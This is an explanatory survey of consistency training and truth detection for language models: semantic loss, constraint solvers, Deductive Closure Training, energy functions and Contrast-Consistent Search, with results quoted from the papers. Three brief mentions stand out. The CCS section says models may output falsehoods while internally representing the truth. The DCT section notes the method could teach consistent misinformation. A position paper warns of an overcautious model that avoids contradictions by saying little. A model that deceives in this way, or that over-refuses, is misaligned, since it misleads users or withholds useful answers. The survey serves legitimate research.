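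The main alternative is soft logic, which replaces "and", "not" and "if" with arithmetic on credences. In its experiments, *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses a version that gives "if A then B" the value min(1, b/a), where a and b are the credences in A and B. The whale rule gets 0.3/0.9, or 0.33, and a loss of 1.10. Measured in log-odds, the pull on "has gills" is now seven times as strong as the pull on "is a fish".

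Soft logic's disadvantage is that the loss depends on how we write the rule. If we rewrite the whale rule as "a whale is not a fish, or it has gills", the same arithmetic gives 0.37 instead of 0.33. But soft logic handles a model's uncertainty better than semantic loss does. If the rule is certain, probability theory requires only that the conclusion be at least as probable as the premise, and min(1, b/a) gives no penalty exactly when this holds. Semantic loss penalises credences of 0.5 and 0.5, because it treats the two statements as independent and so gives a gill-less fish a probability of 25%. It therefore pushes models towards certainty even where their uncertainty breaks no rule. A third approach trains an energy network to score whole sets of statements and doesn't need such hand-written rules.

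### Consistency gains are larger than accuracy gains

Xu and colleagues tested semantic loss on two tasks whose outputs had to follow rules. In one, a small network marked the edges of the shortest path through a 4-by-4 grid, and the marked edges had to form a real path. In the other, another network ranked four types of sushi by a person's taste, and its output had to be a real ranking. Both networks also had truth labels for all their training examples.

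| Network | Outputs that obey the rule | Outputs entirely right | Individual marks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths, without semantic loss | 7.0% | 5.6% | 85.9% |
| Paths, with semantic loss | 69.9% | 28.5% | 83.1% |
| Rankings, without semantic loss | 2.7% | 1.0% | 75.8% |
| Rankings, with semantic loss | 55.3% | 13.6% | 72.4% |

The semantic loss penalty made far more outputs entirely right, which is the more useful measure for someone who wants a path, although the share of individual marks that were right fell slightly. More worryingly, it made validity weaker evidence of correctness. The share of valid paths that were correct fell from about 80% to about 41%, and the share for rankings fell from 37% to 25%. The 80% figure is rough, since the original network produced only about 22 valid paths in 320 tests. But a drop makes sense, because a network without the penalty probably produces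 a valid path only when it has nearly solved the problem, whereas one trained to produce valid paths does so even when it hasn't.

Semantic loss improved accuracy greatly when labels were scarce, but made almost no difference when all the labels were available. Xu and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with only 100 labelled images, and added a penalty for breaking the rule that every image shows exactly one digit. Accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%. The penalty pushes the network to give one digit a high probability for each unlabelled image, which helps if the right digit is already the most probable. Xu and colleagues say they would not expect the same benefit without a strong underlying model.

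Li and colleagues trained a model based on Google's BERT to decide whether one sentence entailed a second, contradicted it or was neutral towards it. Contradiction is symmetric, so a model that answers "contradiction" should give the same answer when the sentences are swapped. They penalised the model for breaking this rule and rules relating three sentences, such as "if P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z". The share of 100,000 test pairs on which the model broke the symmetry rule fell from 16.1% to 1.3%. Its accuracy on two labelled test sets was 90.2% and 84.2%, compared with 90.3% and 84.0% for a model that received the same amount of training without the penalties.

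Much of the gain in consistency came from answering "contradiction" less often. The original model gave this answer for at least one order of the sentences on 27% of the pairs, and the retrained model did so on 5%. Among those pairs, the share with conflicting answers fell from 60% to 24%, a real improvement but much smaller than the overall figures suggest. Many of the new "neutral" answers may be right, since Li and colleagues paired sentences at random within a topic, but the pairs had no labels to check this against. When they removed the truth labels from training, the penalties could push every answer to "neutral", so they concluded that some labelled data is necessary.

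### Other ways to obey a rule without learning the facts

A network can satisfy "if P then Q" by always denying P, without having to learn anything about Q. Researchers who combine neural networks with logic call this kind of failure a shortcut. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) identifies it as a particular problem when rules provide most of the supervision. The gradient can also push a network towards this shortcut. *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022) proves that a broad class of logic losses can favour lowering the credence in the premise even when it is already near zero.

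A network can also learn wrong facts that fit every rule. Suppose it sees images of two digits and is told only that they add up to 3. It can read every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1 and still get the sums right. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such errors to symmetries in the rules. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), they can occur even with plentiful, noiseless data and complete, correct rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) explains that semantic loss is also vulnerable to them.

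If a model's answers obey the rule that a statement and its negation must have opposite truth values, they still obey it when every answer is reversed. Labelling one statement as true or false breaks this symmetry for that statement and its negation, but doesn't affect other pairs unless further rules connect them.

### Repairing answers with a constraint solver

Some systems leave the model as it is and correct its answers afterwards. Nora Kassner and colleagues described one in a draft, *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021), and then in *BeliefBank* (2021). The system stores the model's answers in a memory, and a constraint solver searches for the assignment of true and false that best fits a set of weighted requirements, flipping answers that clash strongly with the others. These requirements include rules that supply outside knowledge, for example that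 an albatross is an animal if it is a bird. The system can also ask the model a question again with relevant stored answers in the prompt.

ConCoRD, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues describe in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022), uses a second model to judge how statements relate to one another, and a solver then picks the answers. It does not need a prepared list of rules, because its outside knowledge comes from the second model, which learned about entailment and contradiction from labelled examples. Mitchell and colleagues found that the best second model may vary between domains, for reasons that are not obvious.

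*Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) compares results for Macaw-Large, a question-answering model, with and without ConCoRD, which repairs contradictions in the model's answers. The test used simple facts about animals and plants. Consistency was the share of implications the model respected, among those whose premise it accepted. Accuracy was measured by the F1 score, which combines how many of the statements the model calls true really are true with how many of the true statements it finds. Adding ConCoRD raised consistency from 0.83 to 0.91 and accuracy from 0.81 to 0.91.

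A solver can fix an isolated error when the model is confident enough about related truths, but it may replace a true answer with a false one if the related answers are wrong too. In the whale example, a solver that picks the most probable assignment allowed by the rule chooses "fish with gills", at 0.27, over "neither", at 0.07, and "gills but not a fish", at 0.03. If we add the statement "a whale is a mammal", the rule that no mammal is a fish, and a credence of 0.8 in "mammal", the correct assignment (a mammal without gills) has a probability of 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.056. The fish with gills has 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.054, so the solver now picks the correct assignment. If the credence in "mammal" were 0.7, it would still pick the fish.

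### Deductive Closure Training

In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) train a model on statements selected for consistency. They start with seed statements. The model writes further statements that each seed implies or contradicts, and gives every statement a credence. A search then finds the most probable consistent assignment of truth values, as in the whale example. They fine-tune the model on the statements marked true and, for fact-checking tasks, also train it to reject those marked false.

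Outside facts can enter only through the seeds. The seeds can come from a trusted source, in which case they stay marked true throughout, or the model can write them itself. Even when the model writes the seeds, a few labelled examples in the prompt show it how to mark statements true or false.

Akyürek and colleagues tested the version in which the model writes its own seeds on Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model. One test used 250 pairs of similar claims, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". Exactly one claim in each pair is true. The column for pairs marked false is calculated from the other three.

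| Training | Both marked true | Both marked false | Both marked correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 34.4% | 18.4% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Seeds only | 20.4% | 28.8% | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| With contradictions | 12.0% | 36.8% | 47.6% | 72.0% |
| With implications and contradictions | 19.2% | 27.6% | 49.6% | 73.0% |

The full method made the model more consistent and raised its accuracy by 9.8 points, but training on the seeds alone gave 9.0 of those points. Training with contradictions reduced the share of pairs marked true by a further 8.4 points and increased the share marked false by 8.0, so the model contradicted itself less but gained little more accuracy.

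Another result gives better evidence that the consistency check itself helps. On a larger set of claims, Akyürek and colleagues got 83.5% accuracy with the full method and 77.5% when they trained on the derived statements without checking them for consistency. Training on the seeds alone gave 80.0%, which was not significantly worse than the full method. The check seems to help mainly by removing bad statements that the model would otherwise learn from.

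They also prove that a simplified version of the method improves the answer to a question under two conditions. The seed answers related to that question must be correct with probability at least p\*, and seeing a correct one must make the right answer at least 1/p\* times as likely on average. If p\* is 0.8, for instance, correct seeds must raise the probability of the right answer from 60% to at least 75%. The simplified version has no consistency check, so the proof relies on the seeds being accurate and useful, which we need truth labels to check.

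The same method spreads falsehoods when the seed statements are false. Akyürek and colleagues used it to teach the model false facts like "country music originated in the United Kingdom", then asked questions whose answers followed from them. With ten false facts, the model gave the intended answer 0.7% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 41.7% of the time after the best version of Deductive Closure Training. This is useful for updating a model when the world changes, but Akyürek and colleagues warn that someone could also use it to train a model on consistent misinformation.

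### Language models trained with semantic loss

Calanzone and colleagues applied semantic loss directly to language models. They asked a model whether each statement was true, took the probabilities of answers such as "yes" and "no" as its credences, and computed the probability that each rule held. They trained on a knowledge base of rules and labelled facts.

If the knowledge base marks the premise of an implication true, the implication holds only when the conclusion is also true. The penalty becomes −log a − log b, which is the ordinary loss for labelling both statements true. The implication thus extends the premise's label to the conclusion, as with the atlas labels in the Paris example. If the knowledge base marks the premise false, the penalty is −log(1 − a). This lowers the premise's probability without affecting the conclusion's, so it avoids the problem with the whale's gills.

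They trained Llama 2 7B in several ways and tested it on facts that they had left out of the rule-based training.

| Training | F1 on facts | Negation consistency | Implication consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Labelled facts, ordinary loss | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Negation rule only | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Implications with labelled premises | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Negation and implications with labelled premises | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

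The negation rule contains no truth labels, so the model trained on it alone is the cleanest test of consistency without outside facts. It contradicted itself less often on negations, but its F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The paper's text describes this change as a 19% improvement, but the table shows a 19% fall. Training on the negation rule also made the model respect far fewer implications.

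The model trained on implications with labelled premises had an F1 score of 0.98, yet it gave a statement and its negation the same answer 99% of the time. The score can't have included the negations, since a model that gives both the same answer gets one of them wrong. Adding the negation rule fixed most of these contradictions but reduced F1 to 0.75. That was still far higher than the original model's score, and the model trained with the negation rule was the most consistent overall.

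The penalty helps most when labels are scarce. When Calanzone and colleagues trained Macaw-Large on 5% of the labelled facts, semantic loss gave an F1 of 0.81 and a consistency of 0.92, compared with 0.72 and 0.82 for ordinary training. With 75% of the facts, ordinary training had a slightly higher F1 (0.97 against 0.95), and both methods reached a consistency of 0.98. A model that learns enough facts becomes consistent without a penalty, at least on implications between those facts.

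Calanzone and colleagues note that their method assumes the rules are correct, and that training on wrong or conflicting rules can make a model less consistent and less fluent. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the size of these effects may differ in newer systems.

### A general objective and its degenerate solutions

In their 2026 position paper, Pres and colleagues argue that many such methods are versions of one objective. They define a consistency function φ that takes a group of related questions and a model's answers, and returns 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 otherwise. Let L be the usual training objective, which we want to maximise. There are three ways to include φ.

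A hard constraint maximises L subject to the average of φ being exactly 0. Ordinary gradient training can't enforce this, so developers have to discard or correct inconsistent answers when the model produces them, much as a solver does. A soft penalty maximises L + λφ, averaged over the model's answers, where λ is the weight. For the whale example, the average of φ is −0.63, and its gradient favours "has gills" over "is not a fish" in the same ratio as semantic loss. The third method, posterior regularisation, finds the consistent distribution of answers closest to the model's current one and moves the model towards it. Pres and colleagues describe Deductive Closure Training as similar to one round of posterior regularisation.

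They argue for a general objective on the grounds that relations between answers are often easier to specify and check than the answers themselves. A language model that can't give the date a war began may still detect that two dates conflict, so it could be used to judge consistency on a large scale.

However, choosing the relation takes care. In the factual example, φ requires a model to give opposite answers to any two statements that contradict each other. This works for a statement and its negation, but not for "Paris is in Italy" and "Paris is in Spain", which contradict each other but are both false. As written, the rule would penalise a model for correctly rejecting both statements, and the model could avoid the penalty by placing Paris in one of the two countries.

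Pres and colleagues warn about an overcautious model that avoids contradictions by saying very little. This is a degenerate solution because it satisfies φ with answers that nobody wants. The model that Li and colleagues trained without labels could have reached a similar solution by answering "neutral".

Pres and colleagues suggest applying consistency training at the end, with a term that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, as an alternative to rewarding helpful and specific answers alongside consistency. Both methods should discourage a model from saying too little, but they don't necessarily discourage coherent falsehoods. For example, "A whale is a fish with gills" is a specific answer, and a model that already gave "a whale is a fish" a credence of 0.9 would not have to change much to produce it. The reward for helpfulness would rule out this answer only if it depended on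 whether the answer is true.

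## Energy functions that score sets of statements

An energy function gives a set of statements a single number, which is low when the statements seem compatible and high when they don't. Unlike a consistency penalty, it doesn't require anyone to write rules. The number can come from weights set by hand, a trained network, or quantities that a language model already computes, so the meaning of a low number depends on the method.

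### Hopfield networks and the symmetry problem

The physicist John Hopfield introduced the best-known energy function of this kind in 1982, as part of a model of memory. A Hopfield network is a set of units with a weight between each pair. In the usual version, each unit has the value +1 or −1. If the units stand for statements, +1 means true and −1 means false. A positive weight means that two statements support each other, and a negative weight means that they conflict. The energy is

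E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs, wᵢⱼ is the weight between statements i and j, and sᵢ and sⱼ are their values. Supporting statements lower the energy when their values match, and conflicting statements lower it when their values differ.

The network updates one unit at a time, choosing the value that gives the lower energy. The energy never rises, so the network settles in a state where changing any one unit would not lower it. Hopfield chose the weights so that stored patterns became such states, which let the network restore a damaged pattern equally well whether or not the stored version was accurate.

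For example, "a whale is a fish" and "a whale has gills" support each other, with a weight of 1, and both conflict with "a whale is a mammal", with a weight of −1.

| Fish | Gills | Mammal | Energy from pairs | Energy with evidence for "mammal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | −3 | −2.5 |
| false | false | true | −3 | −3.5 |
| three other assignments | | true | +1 | +0.5 |
| three other assignments | | false | +1 | +1.5 |

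The pairwise terms alone give the same energy to a fish with gills and a mammal without them. Each term multiplies two values, so reversing every value leaves all the products unchanged. This holds for any number of statements and any weights, so adding more statements that fit together would not distinguish the two cases.

The last column adds an evidence term, −0.5s₃, where s₃ is the value of "a whale is a mammal". The term might represent an observation that whales nurse their young. It contains only one value, so it changes sign when all the values are reversed, and the correct assignment now has the lowest energy. If the evidence had supported the opposite value of s₃, the assignment in which the whale is a fish would have had the lowest energy, by the same margin.

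We can turn energies into probabilities by making each assignment's probability proportional to e⁻ᴱ. Without evidence, the two best assignments each have a probability of 47%. Adding the evidence raises the correct one to 69% and lowers its opposite to 25%. The probability that a whale is a fish falls from 50% to about 28%. The evidence was about a different statement, but it affects this one through the links between them, much as the rule about Paris spread the labels from the atlas.

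A network can still keep a coherent falsehood despite evidence against it. If the network starts with the fish with gills, changing "mammal" to true raises the energy from −2.5 to +0.5, and changing either of the other values also raises it. A network that changes one value at a time therefore keeps this assignment, even though a better one exists. The evidence would need a strength above 2 to change "mammal" from this starting point.

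### Thagard's special unit for evidence

The philosopher Paul Thagard included an evidence term in ECHO, his 1989 computer model of how people choose between rival theories. ECHO has a unit for each hypothesis and each observation. Hypotheses have positive links to the observations they explain and negative links to the hypotheses they contradict or compete with. Each unit has a value between −1 and 1, and ECHO adjusts these values repeatedly until they stop changing. One of Thagard's historical examples was the dispute between Lavoisier's oxygen theory of combustion and the older phlogiston theory.

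ECHO has a special unit for observed data. Its value stays fixed at 1, and it has a positive link to every statement that reports an observation. All the other units start near zero, so neither theory is favored at the start, and the data cause the first changes in the units' values. ECHO can still reject an observation that conflicts with too much else.

Thagard's theory is coherentist, but it gives observations some acceptability of their own. Many coherentists answer the isolation objection this way. How well the special unit works depends on the person who decides which statements count as observations. If someone linked it to "a whale has gills", ECHO would favour the claim that a whale is a fish.

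### Training a network to detect contradictions

Hopfield's energy and ECHO both need someone to specify how the statements relate. Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, instead train a network to compute an energy directly from text. They want it to catch contradictions that don't appear in any pair of statements. For example, "the train arrives at either 8 AM or 9 AM", "the train does not arrive at 8 AM" and "the train does not arrive at 9 AM" cannot all be true, although any two of them can.

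Their network joins the statements in random order, reads them with RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, and outputs one number. They train it on pairs of sets, one consistent and one inconsistent, with a margin loss:

L = max(0, E(consistent) − E(inconsistent) + α).

The loss is zero when the inconsistent set's energy exceeds the consistent set's by at least the margin α. If α is 1 and the consistent and inconsistent sets have energies of 0.2 and 0.9, the loss is 0.3, and training pushes the energies further apart. The loss depends only on the difference between the energies, so Song and colleagues use separate labelled sets to choose the energy above which they call a set inconsistent.

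They also merge sets to make harder comparisons, which gives eight contrasts in all. C is a consistent set, I is an inconsistent one, and CC, CI and II are merged pairs. Six contrasts require C and CC to have lower energy than each of I, CI and II. The other two require CI to have lower energy than I, and I to have lower energy than II. These two assume that some inconsistent sets are more inconsistent than others, which does not follow from logic. Adding harmless statements to a set with a contradiction cannot make the set entirely true, but the network learns to give the larger set a lower energy.

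Song and colleagues built two datasets. Set-LConVQA contains questions and answers about pictures, without the pictures. In one inconsistent set, the desk is brown in one answer and pink in another. Set-SNLI contains sentences combined by logical rules, and some of its contradictions need three or more sentences. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for consistent and inconsistent sets. Labeling every set the same way scores at most 0.416.

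| Method | Set-LConVQA | Set-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, comparing statements in pairs | 0.566 | 0.493 |
| GPT-4o, reading the whole set | 0.926 | 0.710 |
| Ordinary classifier, trained on both datasets | 0.913 | 0.967 |
| Energy network, trained on both datasets | 0.969 | 0.941 |
| Energy network, trained on Set-LConVQA only | 0.987 | 0.432 |
| Energy network, trained on Set-SNLI only | 0.508 | 0.981 |

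The small network beat OpenAI's now outdated GPT-4o, but only after training on the kind of contradiction in the test. When trained on one dataset and tested on the other, it did little better than always giving the same answer. Training on another 200 examples from the new dataset raised the scores in the last two rows from 0.432 to 0.727 and from 0.508 to 0.914. Low energy therefore seems to show only that a set of statements is free of the kinds of contradiction the network was trained on.

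The energy network had a clearer advantage over the ordinary classifier at finding which answers caused the contradiction. It identified exactly those answers in 92% of sets, compared with 78% for the classifier and 73% for GPT-4o. Song and colleagues attribute this advantage to the contrasts between degrees of inconsistency.

The network was then tested on GPT-4o's own answers to questions such as whether carbon dioxide increases or decreases the population of polar bears. About half of the sets of answers were inconsistent. The network classified 68.7% of the sets correctly, while GPT-4o classified 59.9% correctly when it checked its own answers. However, the network caught only 54.8% of the inconsistent sets.

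All these tests measure contradiction rather than truth. If the desk in the missing picture is pink, the tests still count low energy as correct for a set of answers that consistently describes it as brown. The training pairs likewise did not teach the network to distinguish a coherent falsehood from a coherent truth.

### Corrupting a claim and rebuilding it

In *The Energy of Falsehood*, Gautam, Talreja and Jha (2026) propose DiffuTruth, a method that returns to Hopfield's idea that a damaged pattern slides back to a stored one. They hypothesise that true claims are resting states of a suitably trained model and false claims are not. If we damage a true claim, the model should restore it, but if we damage "the Roman Empire fell in 2020", the model should drift to a nearby fact, perhaps changing the date to 476.

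The method uses a text diffusion model, which learns to recover text from noise. It converts a claim to numbers, adds random noise up to the halfway point of a 1,000-step schedule, and then removes the noise to produce a new version. A second model estimates the probability that the new version contradicts the original. This probability is the energy, so a claim that keeps its meaning has low energy.

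Gautam and colleagues call their measure semantic energy. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) had already used that name for a different measure, which groups sampled answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, but scores the groups from the model's raw outputs rather than its probabilities.

The diffusion model was trained on 20,000 claims that Wikipedia supports, taken from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset that people made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. The main test used 500 supported and 500 refuted claims from the same dataset. A second test used HOVER, a dataset of claims that require facts from several Wikipedia articles to check. The classifier in the table judges whether a claim fits with the sentence "This is a true statement", and the hybrid averages the classifier's score with the energy-based score.

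| Method | AUROC on FEVER | AUROC on HOVER |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reconstruction error | 0.541 | 0.589 |
| Semantic energy | 0.640 | 0.566 |
| Classifier | 0.710 | 0.525 |
| Hybrid of energy and classifier | 0.725 | 0.566 |

The hybrid, which adds the energy to the classifier, achieved the headline result of 0.725 on FEVER. This was only 0.015 higher than the classifier alone, and the energy alone was less accurate than the classifier. The gain also depended on the amount of noise. With a quarter of the full noise schedule instead of half, the hybrid scored 0.682, which is worse than the classifier alone. Choosing the right amount of noise requires labelled claims.

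On HOVER, the energy did better than the classifier, which Gautam and colleagues take as evidence that stability under noise is a general property of truth. But the raw reconstruction error did better than both, although it measures only how far the numbers moved, without regard to meaning. All the HOVER scores are also close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

Unlike Song and colleagues, Gautam and colleagues tested their energy function against truth labels. The energy modestly predicts those labels, but it directly measures how closely a claim resembles the patterns that the diffusion model learned. Those patterns came from claims already marked as supported, so the choice of training data relied on truth labels, even though the paper calls the method unsupervised. A diffusion model trained on widely repeated misconceptions might restore them equally well. Gautam and colleagues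 did not test this, but they recommend presenting the score to users as a "consistency metric" rather than a definitive measure of truth.

### Energy that spills between tokens

A language model may already contain a usable energy. Its last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. To turn logits into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all the results.

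In *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026) use a model's logits to compute two energies for the same text. Suppose a model has written "The capital of Italy is" and gives "Rome" a logit of 12. They treat −12 as the energy of the text ending in "Rome". The model then computes new logits for the token after "Rome". The negative logarithm of the sum of these logits' exponentials gives a second energy for the same text, because the sum covers every possible next token. If the second energy is −15, the two differ by 3, and they call this difference spilled energy.

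Minut and colleagues argue that the gap between the two energies should be zero. The probability of a text is a product of fractions, one for each token, and the denominator of each fraction should cancel the numerator of the one before. The two energies correspond to these two terms. Minut and colleagues acknowledge that neither the model's architecture nor its training forces the energies to be equal, and they propose treating a large gap as a sign of error.

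However, a gap does not break any rule of probability. If we add the same constant to every logit at one step, the probabilities stay the same but the energy computed from the sum shifts by that constant. *A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion* (2026) gives this identity for a different type of network. We could therefore shift any language model's logits, step by step, until every gap was zero, and the model would still give every answer the same probability and make the same mistakes. Only experiments can show whether spilled energy detects errors.

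Minut and colleagues first tested spilled energy on sums of 13-digit numbers, making wrong answers by adding random offsets to the correct ones. It reliably separated right answers from wrong ones, even when the offset was between 1 and 10. They then used nine benchmarks, including trivia, mathematics, film reviews and pronoun puzzles. The table gives average AUROC for their measure, for the logit of the answer, and for trained probes. The probe figures are averages over probes trained on each of the nine datasets in turn, so they mostly measure how well a probe transfers to a new task.

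| Model | Spilled energy | Logit of the answer | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

These averages are good for a method that needs no training, but scores varied widely between benchmarks. On TriviaQA, spilled energy scored between 0.79 and 0.92. On Winogrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, it scored between 0.48 and 0.55, about as good as guessing. A probe trained and tested on the same dataset beat spilled energy on five of the nine benchmarks for Llama 3 8B Instruct. On film reviews, the probe scored 0.96 and spilled energy scored 0.48.

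The advantage of spilled energy over plain logits also depends on how we combine the token scores of a longer answer. The table uses the minimum across tokens for spilled energy and the maximum for logits. With the minimum for both, logits score 0.73 on the original Llama 3 8B and spilled energy scores 0.69. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, switching spilled energy from the minimum to the maximum lowers its score from 0.73 to 0.50. Someone using the method on a new model would need labelled answers to know which choice works.

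Commas, full stops and the first words of sentences can have large gaps even in correct text, because many different tokens could plausibly follow. Minut and colleagues therefore measure only the tokens that contain the answer. For open-ended questions, they use another language model to find these tokens and leave out the cases where it fails to find them.

This evaluation measures correctness, which the tests of the set-consistency network did not, because its benchmarks mark answers right or wrong. But spilled energy scores each answer alone, without comparing it with other statements. Minut and colleagues say the signal reflects the model's confidence, which raises the same concern as answer voting. They did not report separate results for self-consistent errors.

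*Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) trains a probe on answers labeled right or wrong, using features that include a measure of free energy, a quantity borrowed from physics. The probe can learn from the labels which energy patterns go with errors, so the method doesn't have to assume that low energy means truth. The paper reports a mean AUROC of 0.763 across six models and six datasets, compared with 0.650 for semantic entropy.

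### Adding retrieved evidence to the energy

An older method puts outside evidence into the energy itself. VENCE, which Chen, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Converge to the Truth*, corrects false claims with as few changes as possible. It retrieves two passages from Wikipedia and gives each version of the claim an energy with three parts:

E = E(fluency) + E(evidence) + E(edits).

The first part is low when a language model assigns the wording a high probability. The second is the negative logarithm of the probability a separate verifier model gives that the passages support the claim. The third is the number of words that differ from the original claim.

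Suppose the claim is "One True Thing is a German film", and the passages describe an American film. If the verifier gives the original a 5% probability of being supported, its evidence energy is 3.00. If it gives "One True Thing is an American film" 90%, the evidence energy falls to 0.11. Changing the nationality counts as one edit and adds 1, so the total still falls by 1.89 if both versions are equally fluent. If the passages did not mention nationality, the evidence energy would be about the same for both versions, and the 1 added for the edit would favour keeping the original claim.

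VENCE proposes an edit, accepts or rejects it based partly on the change in energy, and repeats this 20 times. It sometimes accepts an edit that raises the energy, which helps it avoid getting stuck the way the Hopfield network did at the fish with gills. At the end, it keeps the accepted version with the lowest energy.

Chen and colleagues tested the parts of the energy function separately on claims from FEVER. They used SARI, which scores from 0 to 100 how well the words a system adds, deletes and keeps match a reference correction. The full energy scored 53.6, and removing the evidence part lowered the score by about 13 points. Without that part, the energy could still favour a fluent sentence close to the original, but it included no direct check of facts such as whether a film was American or German.

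The evidence part has its own errors. The verifiers trained on FEVER were right only 72–73% of the time on that dataset. A claim can also gain support by becoming vaguer. In one run, the first edit changed "a German film" to "a film", which the passages support, but this removed the nationality. In a human evaluation of 100 claims, the judges found that the evidence supported 84% of VENCE's outputs, but that only 75% corrected the original error. The best earlier system that learned without example corrections scored 81% and 55%.

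## Finding a truth direction from statements and their negations

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) uses a consistency rule to search a model's activations, without changing the model as a consistency penalty does. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced the method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) because a model trained to imitate people, or to write text that people rate highly, can output falsehoods even if its activations distinguish true from false. They wanted to recover this distinction without truth labels, since people can't label answers to questions they can't answer themselves. They assumed that a model's representation of truth must be consistent across negations, and that few other features of the activations would be.

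### How the method works

We start with a list of yes/no questions and build a contrast pair from each, such as "Is Paris in France? Yes" and "Is Paris in France? No". We run both texts through the model and record its activations at the last token. The two sets of activations should differ in two main ways, because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, we normalise the activations: we subtract the average for all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts.

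We then train a linear probe on the normalised activations φ. Its output is p = σ(θ·φ + b), where θ is a direction in activation space, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Let p⁺ be the output for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the output for the "No" text. Training lowers the average over all pairs of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, which is zero when at least one output is 0. Without the confidence loss, a probe could reach zero loss by giving every text 0.5.

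| Pair | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Consistent, reversed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Inconsistent | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

To answer a question, we average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and check whether the result is above 0.5. We still have to decide whether a high output means "true" or "false", because the first two rows have the same loss.

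### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six language models, all now long outdated, on ten datasets. The tasks included judging reviews, identifying topics and choosing the ending of a story. The researchers balanced the answers so that guessing would score 50%. The averages below leave out one model, T0, which was trained on nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
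| The model's own answers | 62.8% |
| The model's own answers, adjusted to a 50/50 split | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Top principal component of the contrast pairs | 70.1% |
| Two-cluster search on the contrast pairs | 70.2% |
| Probe trained with truth labels | 83.7% |

CCS was 4 points more accurate than the adjusted answers, and its accuracy varied about half as much across prompt wordings. The probe trained with labels did much better, so CCS missed a good deal of the information in the activations.

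Some results suggest that CCS did not just reproduce the model's outputs or depend on a quirk of one dataset. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets. In another test, Burns and colleagues set up the model DeBERTa so that its outputs would contain little information about whether a review was positive. The outputs gave 71.6% accuracy, while CCS gave 93.7%.

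Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of one model's adjusted answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose slightly from 82.1% to 83.8%. But none of the other five models lost more than 3 points, so, as Huben (2022) noted in *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge*, the test could show little about whether CCS is robust. Burns and colleagues also found that starting the prompt with correct answers had a similar effect. UnifiedQA may therefore have done worse because the prompt was unusual rather than because the answers in it were false.

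### How much the contrast pairs achieve alone

The two contrast-pair baselines in the table subtract the "No" activations from the "Yes" activations of each pair and look for structure in the differences, without using the CCS loss. The first takes the top principal component, which is the direction along which the differences vary most. The second looks for a direction along which they form two clusters. Both came within about a point of CCS. In *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, Emmons (2023) concluded that the pairs account for almost all of CCS's success.

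The principal component does, however, reward something similar to the CCS loss. Let x and y be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction. Normalisation makes their averages zero, so the variance of their difference is

Var(x − y) = E[x²] + E[y²] − 2E[xy].

The first two terms resemble confidence because they are large when the texts lie far from zero. The last term resembles consistency because it increases the variance when the two texts lie on opposite sides of zero. For example, a pair at +1 and −1 contributes 4 to the average, while a pair with both texts at +1 contributes nothing.

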